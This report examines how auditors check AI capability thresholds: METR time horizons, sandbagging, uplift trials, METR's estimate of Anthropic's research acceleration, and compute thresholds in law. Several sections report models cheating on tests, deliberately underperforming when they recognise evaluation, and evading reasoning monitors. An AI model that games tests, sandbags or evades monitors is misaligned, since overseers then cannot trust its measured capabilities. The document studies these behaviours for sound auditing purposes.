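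For those systems, repeated attempts matter a great deal. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who tries five similar companies has an 83% chance of breaking into at least one. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about 30%.

### METR's time horizons and the scoring rule

METR's time horizon turns results on many tasks into one number. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, has the model attempt it, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

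*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the human time, *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. A threshold for AI research or hacking could use such a number, for example by requiring more safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours, roughly a working week.

The reliability of a time-horizon estimate depends on the tasks near the horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to bracket the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The central estimate would put Opus 4.6 well below a 40-hour threshold, but the interval means it could have been above.

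A model's measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task set in January, it recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier intervals, but a model close to a threshold could still have moved from one side to the other. A threshold stated in hours should therefore include the version of the task set.

As with GPT-5.4, METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test:

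| Rule for attempts with cheating | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model and answers. For example, suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on eight and fails eight. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the auditor leaves those attempts out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above the 50% that defines the horizon. METR has few very long tasks, so a handful of decisions about how to count cheating can move the curve a long way.

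If the threshold were 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it under the first rule and above it under the other two. None of the rules is clearly right, because an attempt that involves cheating doesn't show whether the model can do the work. Counting the attempt as a success may overstate the model's ability, while counting it as a failure may understate it. METR didn't consider these estimates robust.

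Wrongly concluding that a model is below a threshold does more harm than needless caution. An auditor should therefore choose the main scoring rule before testing, calculate the result under the other rules as well, and accept that the model is below the threshold only if the result holds under all of them. If it doesn't, the best remedy is to fix the flaw in the test and rerun the affected tasks.

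METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of limited capacity, METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all. A developer whose threshold depended on METR's figure might have to decide on safeguards without it.

### METR's November 2026 update

On November 20, METR published new measurements of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review.

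The longer tasks address the problem that Opus 4.6 exposed, since a test can only give an upper bound on a model's capability if it includes tasks that the best models fail. The open-ended tasks address a different weakness, which is that most earlier tasks had answers a computer could check, and developers can train models intensively on such tasks. Research also involves choosing which questions to pursue, and it may take months to learn whether a choice was good.

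METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments.

For an AI research threshold, a long time horizon on coding tasks no longer looks like enough evidence that a model could replace a researcher. Nor should a developer cite only the tasks its model does worst on as evidence that it is below the threshold. The judgement tests also have limits. A small group of experts may share tastes that other good researchers don't, and a model whose designs they reject might succeed with better elicitation.

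Internal company data suggest a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users, a difference that a single time horizon would hide.

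Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's method and a general index of model ability are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from whose times are used as the human baseline. METR's testers are generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster.

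His argument is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do any 16-hour job, but it is less useful for showing that a model is below a threshold. Researchers at OpenAI use agents to get work done, and they don't retry each failed task with a larger budget and a better harness to see whether the agent could succeed. Success rates in everyday use therefore tend to understate maximum ability, which is what a capability threshold usually concerns.

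### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. A model can recognise a test and still try its best. The danger is that a model could recognise a test, work out that a high score would lead to restrictions, and hold back.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also did slightly worse on some of OpenAI's biology tests. thezvi worries about sandbagging, but chance or a change in training could also explain a small drop, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

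There is stronger evidence that awareness of being tested changes what models choose to do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed someone was testing them. This shows that a model's beliefs about a test can affect the result, but it doesn't show that models also hide dangerous skills.

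Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold if the model might have held back. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is above the threshold, and uses a test that any model above it will pass if it tries. If no model ever holds back, a failure reduces the 20% to zero. If a model above the threshold has a 10% chance of holding back, a failure leaves a 2.4% chance that the model is above it. If the chance of holding back is 50%, a failure leaves an 11% chance.

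Repeating the test doesn't help if the model holds back every time. After a thousand failures, the earlier formula would give an upper bound of 0.3%, but that bound is valid only if the model wasn't holding back. Auditors therefore need evidence about whether it was, and no one has a reliable figure for how often current models hold back.

A model's awareness of being tested has little effect on a finding that it has crossed a threshold, because it can't produce a working exploit by trying less. The possibility of sandbagging therefore doesn't cast doubt on OpenAI's conclusions that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement. But it is a reason to examine more closely OpenAI's conclusion that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol is below High for self-improvement, and its decision to treat both models as High, not Critical, for biology.

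### What the remedies achieve

Auditors can make tests more like ordinary work, read the model's reasoning, examine its internal activity, or train it further on the task. More realistic tests give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but auditors can't confirm from its answers alone that it mistook the test for ordinary work. Reading the reasoning is useful while models write down what they are thinking, but GPT-6.2 Astra's results suggest that this is becoming less dependable.

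In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators compared several remedies for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed, and measuring their internal activity was promising but could easily give misleading results.

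Further training worked better. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the underperforming models consistently recovered their full ability. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had deliberately underperformed. This matters less for a capability threshold, because the auditor needs to know what the model can do and doesn't need to know why it did badly before.

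The result may not apply to models that learned to underperform in some other way, because the researchers created the underperformance themselves and other kinds might be harder to train out. The method also needs a correct demonstration, which an auditor can easily supply for a standard programming problem but not for the kind of original weapons research that defines CB-2. Finally, the auditor must be able to train the model further, and many evaluators don't have that access.

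When further training isn't possible, an auditor can compare the result with other evidence. An unusually low score on a dangerous task needs an explanation if the model does well on ordinary virology tasks of similar difficulty, or if an earlier checkpoint scored much higher. Such gaps can justify marking the result "undetermined", though they don't prove sandbagging.

### Skill tests and human uplift trials

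In a skill test, the model does the work itself, for example by answering questions about laboratory problems. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how well they do. Uplift trials are rarer because they are slow and expensive, but for some thresholds they test much more directly whether the model is below the threshold.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by the research group Active Site in February 2026, reports a large study of 153 novices. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from genetic material. One group could use the internet and AI models, and the other could use only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know who was in which group.

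AI made no clear difference to the main outcome, which was completing the core sequence of tasks. The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, or about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

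So few people finished that the trial couldn't measure the main effect precisely. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. A 7-point gain would roughly double the success rate of the group without AI. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out that they doubled a novice's small chance of success.

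Anthropic's two weapons thresholds need different evidence:

| Threshold | What a skill test can contribute | What a trial with novices can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1: significant help to someone with a basic technical background | Whether the model knows enough to help | Whether people can turn that knowledge into results |
| CB-2: standing in for the scarce experts needed for a new weapon | Whether the model can do parts of the experts' work | Very little, because novices may fail in the laboratory however good the model's ideas are |

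The trial is therefore much more relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2. For CB-2, an auditor would want either specialist reviews of the model's original designs or a trial in which trained scientists work on a safe but new research problem with and without the model.

Trials also involve elicitation, because the result depends on how well participants use the model. Novices may ask poor questions, miss good advice or trust bad advice. A malicious user with months to practise could get more from the same model than the participants did, so a small effect in a trial isn't an upper bound on what the model makes possible.

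The biggest practical problem with the trial is that its models are out of date. They were already more than six months old when Active Site published its results, and developers have since released several more capable generations. A skill test takes hours or days, so an auditor can run it on every new version. The two methods work best together, because an auditor can give the trial's models and a new model the same skill test and compare the scores. The trial is still informative if the new model scores about the same, but if it scores much higher, as a late-2026 model probably would, the trial's weak result no longer supports a claim that the new model is below CB-1.

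## METR's check of research speed at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI research partly concerns how fast the whole company improves its models, so checking it requires internal records as well as model tests. METR examined this twice in the autumn of 2026, first by testing a model from outside and then by working with Anthropic's own data for eleven weeks. Anthropic changed its declaration five days after METR published the second study.

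### What the threshold measures

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which observers call "dramatic acceleration", is to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic defines doubling as making, in one year, the progress that would take "two years at baseline".

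If *v* is the current pace and *v*₀ the baseline, the acceleration is *A* = *v*/*v*₀, and a doubling means *A* ≥ 2. The baseline matters as much as the current pace. If a capability index rises by 19 points a year, the acceleration is 1.9 against a baseline of 10 points, but 2.1 against a baseline of 9.

Anthropic has to compare its pace both with what it would expect without significant contributions from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without them. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering explains a substantial part of the doubling. A company that doubled its pace by hiring thousands of engineers wouldn't meet the threshold. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

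The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes such a doubling or only expects one. Zinner explains that expectations matter because benchmark results come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof will make its safety decisions late.

### Anthropic's denial and METR's first test

In the Opus 5.5 system card of September 22, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. It added that the model was far from able to substitute for its researchers. Anthropic thus denied that it had met the threshold by either route.

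METR had ten business days with the model before that release and tested it on five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about concepts. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

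The tasks were better suited to the first question than to the second, which is about the company's recent history and can't be answered by giving a model problems to solve. METR said it was not verifying compliance with any specific threshold, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic described the outside findings as consistent with its own conclusion, but results from five tasks on one model would probably have been consistent with an acceleration of either 1.7 or 2.2.

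### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR had already found that Anthropic's published evidence on automated research could be weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on this topic in the company's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research well before automating it completely.

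METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that possibility. METR did the work from August 12 to October 29, so it was still working on it when Anthropic issued its September denial. The assessment was separate from the arrangement under which six METR employees later received employee-level access.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

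The data included scores for models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received permission to use those models. METR could look for errors in Anthropic's interpretation of the scores, but it couldn't rerun the tests to verify them.

Anthropic also withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Midway through the review, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question.

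### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index developed by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. This helps because no single benchmark stays useful for long. Early models fail nearly every question, and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. Researchers can compare models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and place all the models on a common scale.

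METR then compared how quickly Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later pace was about 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). In other words, Anthropic's models gained about as much in the past year as in the two years before it.

The interval includes 2, so the measurement can't settle whether Anthropic had doubled its pace. It is also narrower than the real uncertainty, because it covers only errors in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis change the result:

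| Source of uncertainty | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| Errors in the models' scores | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so METR couldn't use the fit to dismiss the low estimates. METR had two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making its later growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

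METR's overall conclusion has a wider range. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is a judgement, not a statistical interval, and it takes into account evidence that METR couldn't publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes some disagreement within the team.

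METR's comparison exaggerates the acceleration if Anthropic was unusually slow during the baseline months before October 2025. The policy calls for a baseline without significant help from AI, so the comparison understates the acceleration if AI was already speeding up research in those months.

An average over the year can also understate the latest pace. If Anthropic's pace rose steadily from the old rate and averaged 1.9 times that rate over the year, it would have reached about 2.8 times the old rate by the end. METR's data are too uncertain to establish that this happened, but the latest pace is more relevant than the average to a threshold that covers expected progress.

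### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its best guess was about 80%, with substantial uncertainty.

The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher said that testing an idea used to take a day or two of preparation, so staff skipped some experiments, but with AI's help they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, which is a good reason to treat the 80% as a rough guess.

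In informal Slack polls, staff also estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave the polls little weight. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this estimate was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it wouldn't mean the company's models were improving 12 times as fast. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes to work that AI speeds up, and the other half to waiting for training runs. Making the first half 12 times faster cuts the total time to 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 54% of what it was, so the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

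Anthropic's September wording is also ambiguous when applied to the 80% estimate. If the total acceleration were 2.2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.96 times the baseline. This would meet the policy's conditions on pace and on AI's contribution, because AI would explain a substantial part of a doubling. But on a strict reading, the "AI-attributable" acceleration could still be considered below 2. A checker would need to ask Anthropic which calculation it had used.

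### How unreleased models changed the estimate

Anthropic gave METR data on three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. METR dated unreleased models by when most employees could use them, which let it place them on the same timeline as public releases.

Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that adding the recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9. The two figures come from different documents, so differences in method may explain part of the change. Both lie within METR's confidence interval.

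The change still matters because the estimate is so close to the threshold. With an estimate of 1.7, the true baseline would have to be 15% lower than the measured one for the acceleration to reach 2, but with an estimate of 1.9, it would only have to be 5% lower.

thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by a return to the old pace. Such a jump would raise the average for only a year, while the threshold requires a trend that seems likely to continue. A lasting increase in pace looks more plausible once the newer internal models are included.

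Checks of released models alone would have missed much of this evidence. METR's November 20 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covered public models, so it could provide evidence about those models' skills but not about how far Anthropic's research had moved beyond them. For a threshold based on how fast a company's research moves, the newest internal model is often the most informative and is also the hardest for outsiders to examine.

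### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

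The redactions affect the threshold's conditions differently:

| Condition | METR's conclusion | Evidence in the public version | Evidence that Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress has doubled | Probably about twice as fast, with wide uncertainty | The AECI estimate and alternative analyses | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI explains a substantial part | Probably most of it | Accounts of interviews and staff polls | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh other explanations |
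| Further acceleration is likely | A significant risk | METR's finding that it saw no major bottleneck over the next 12 months | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models |

Readers have the most evidence about the pace of research and the least about the future. METR also admitted its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The public version lacks the material an outside expert would need to question METR's final view.

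Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended them more fully in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially valuable and could show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

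This is a strong reason to withhold a list of techniques, but it doesn't explain why a second group of reviewers couldn't read the full report in confidence. thezvi suggests that Congress could subpoena it, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Either arrangement would let someone else test METR's reasoning without giving the details to competitors.

### Whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold

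METR also revisited Anthropic's earlier denial. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the speedup from AI was significant but said it was less than a doubling. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered an overall acceleration above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

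METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold with the models it had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it.

The public statement in August was therefore defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But "less than a factor of 2" would also be true of 1.2, and a reader deciding whether safeguards were urgent would want to know the actual figure. METR thought the public statement understated the acceleration.

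After reading her colleagues' November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. thezvi quotes her post. An estimate of 1.9 is consistent with her view, because the true figure could easily be above 2 and the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects.

Other observers doubt that the index measures real progress well enough to support such a conclusion. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which predates METR's assessment, suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent results. It adds that Claude Mythos Preview's unusually large gain may have come from a larger model and more computing power, in which case later models might return to a slower pace.

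METR's findings are fairly good evidence against the second explanation, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and the later internal models kept improving. The findings are less helpful for judging whether Anthropic's benchmarks overstate its models' abilities. METR suggested that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be evidence against overstatement. Testing the unreleased models on private tasks would have been the most direct way to find out, but METR didn't do this.

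The benchmarks are also becoming too easy. Indices of this kind usually assume that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as its ability grows, so a small change in a score near the top represents a large change in estimated ability. On a standard logistic curve, going from 96% to 98% implies about nine times as much improvement as going from 50% to 52%. A few faulty questions could therefore greatly distort the estimate.

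The AECI mainly covers tasks with clear goals and gradable answers, and METR was uncertain how far the gains extend to broader work. If models were getting better at coding twice as fast but no faster at choosing which experiments to run, even an accurate index could show a doubling that exaggerated the improvement in their research ability.

The estimate was higher than some informed people expected. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result, but the problems with the index remain.

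### How Anthropic's declaration changed

Anthropic changed its declaration on November 10, in a revised prospectus for its planned stock market listing. According to Zinner, the company determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The company distinguished this basis from what it had observed in its current models.

In its original prospectus, dated October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amended prospectus of November 2, the company added that it had failed to recognise one in time in the past and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later, so the publication can't have prompted the first warning, though Anthropic's researchers had been discussing the data with METR for weeks.

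In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before the final change, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. That is compatible with the final change because the company's expected pace can meet the threshold even if no current model could replace its researchers. The November declaration, which relied on a forecast, also doesn't prove that the September denial was false, because in September Anthropic was describing what its measures showed.

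That forecast is difficult to check because Anthropic did not specify in the prospectus which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when, and METR's public report omits the forecasts METR saw. Now that Anthropic has declared the threshold met, it matters more whether the company adopts the measures its policy describes.

Those measures include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats from people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans to systematically assess whether its models are aligned with human intentions and to produce risk reports subject to outside review. In the November prospectus, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. McCandlish had promised on November 5 that the company would report within weeks on its pace of progress, its position under the policy and new safety measures.

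An outside reviewer could check some of this from system records, such as when the new monitoring started and which teams it covered. To judge whether the monitoring started in time, the reviewer would also need the forecasts and the date when Anthropic first had good reason to expect a doubling. METR's finding about the July models suggests that this date could be several months before the November declaration.

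## Checking thresholds of training compute, revenue and users

METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data, and its estimate's range still included values above and below the threshold. Lawmakers have mostly avoided such measurements when deciding which models and companies to regulate. They rely on scale thresholds, mainly training compute and revenue, because a company can calculate both without testing a model.

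A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model whose capabilities could be tested. A large run takes thousands of chips, which the developer has to reserve in advance, so it knows roughly how many operations they will perform. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), training compute is also useful because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. The Commission accepts that this number is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

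California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

### The current figures

Laws express training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations.

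| Law | Training compute | Revenue or users |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year |

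The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

In California and Illinois, a company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", and one that also exceeds the revenue threshold has heavier duties. In the EU, the AI Act presumes from compute alone that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU market. The business-user figure in Annex XIII of the Act creates a presumption that a model has a high impact on the market, which the Commission can consider when it decides whether to place the model in the systemic-risk class.

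The EU chose its training compute threshold when far fewer models reached it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that a training run of this size then cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission can change the threshold, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the year's priorities. The changes to the Act that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) described in July did not alter the threshold.

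The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations will also soon cover many more models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it today, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The Commission describes one method based on the model and another based on the hardware. For most large language models, the first is

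*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is the training compute, *P* the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* the number of tokens it processes in training. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of learning. The model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust each parameter.

Outsiders can use this formula when a developer publishes both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula then gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites the same figure from RTR, an Austrian regulator. Developers of closed models seldom publish either number.

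The formula is reliable only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a small part of the network for each token, so the auditor has to count only the parameters in use. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, counting all of them would overstate the compute twentyfold.

The second method starts from the chips:

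*C* = *N* × *H* × *U* × *L*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *H* the peak speed of each in operations per second, *U* the utilisation (the share of that peak the chips achieve on average) and *L* the length of the run in seconds.

A chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision. Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a developer trains in 8-bit and reports utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but takes the peak speed from the 16-bit column of the data sheet, its compute estimate will be about half the correct figure.

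### A run that one disputed figure decides

Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.59 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ at 40% utilisation, just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but falls just below it, to 0.91 × 10²⁵, at 35%. The total equals the threshold at 38.6% utilisation.

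The developer reports a utilisation of 35%. An auditor can test that figure by asking for the inputs to the other formula. If the model is dense, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 39%. One of the developer's figures must be wrong. Training software usually logs how many tokens it processes per second, so the auditor can check whether the average is closer to 6.6 million, which would fit 39%, or 5.8 million, which would fit 35%.

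The two methods can give different totals even when a developer reports honestly. To save memory, developers often have chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The Commission doesn't require providers to count this repeated work, but a chip's own counters include it. If the chips repeat the whole first pass, they do eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. Only 30 percentage points of a measured utilisation of 40% would then count, and the total would fall to 0.78 × 10²⁵ operations.

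The Commission also accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. An honest estimate of 0.91 × 10²⁵ could therefore belong to a run of 1.18 × 10²⁵. Auditors should spend the most effort on estimates between about 0.77 × 10²⁵ and the 10²⁵ threshold, because the true figure could be above the threshold. Providers have to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and auditors can start from that documentation.

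These checks depend on the developer's own records, though a cloud company renting out the chips will have a separate record of the hours. Neither formula can reveal a training run that the developer never mentioned. Finding one would require an account of all the company's chips. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power as well as how it trains its models.

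### What counts towards the total

Two auditors who agree on the figures for every chip can still reach different totals for training compute if they count different activities. The European Commission says providers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, and gives examples. The state laws have shorter rules. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same rule in Illinois.

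| Activity | EU guidelines | California and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the models whose weights the developer merged | Counts | Not mentioned |
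| Training a larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Whether rejected samples count can decide whether a model crosses the compute threshold. For example, a developer might use 0.85 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its model, and use another model with 100 billion parameters to write ten trillion tokens of practice problems, of which it keeps the best tenth. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the whole batch takes 0.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the kept tenth takes 0.02 × 10²⁵. If the developer counts only the problems it kept, its total is 0.87 × 10²⁵, but under the EU's rule, which also counts the rejected ones, it is 1.05 × 10²⁵.

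Reinforcement learning raises a similar issue, because the model generates many attempts at each task and learns from their scores. The Commission doesn't say in its examples whether the compute used to generate these attempts counts. Under its general rule, this compute seems to count, since the model couldn't have improved without the attempts. An auditor who uses only 6 × *P* × *D* for the first training run will miss it.

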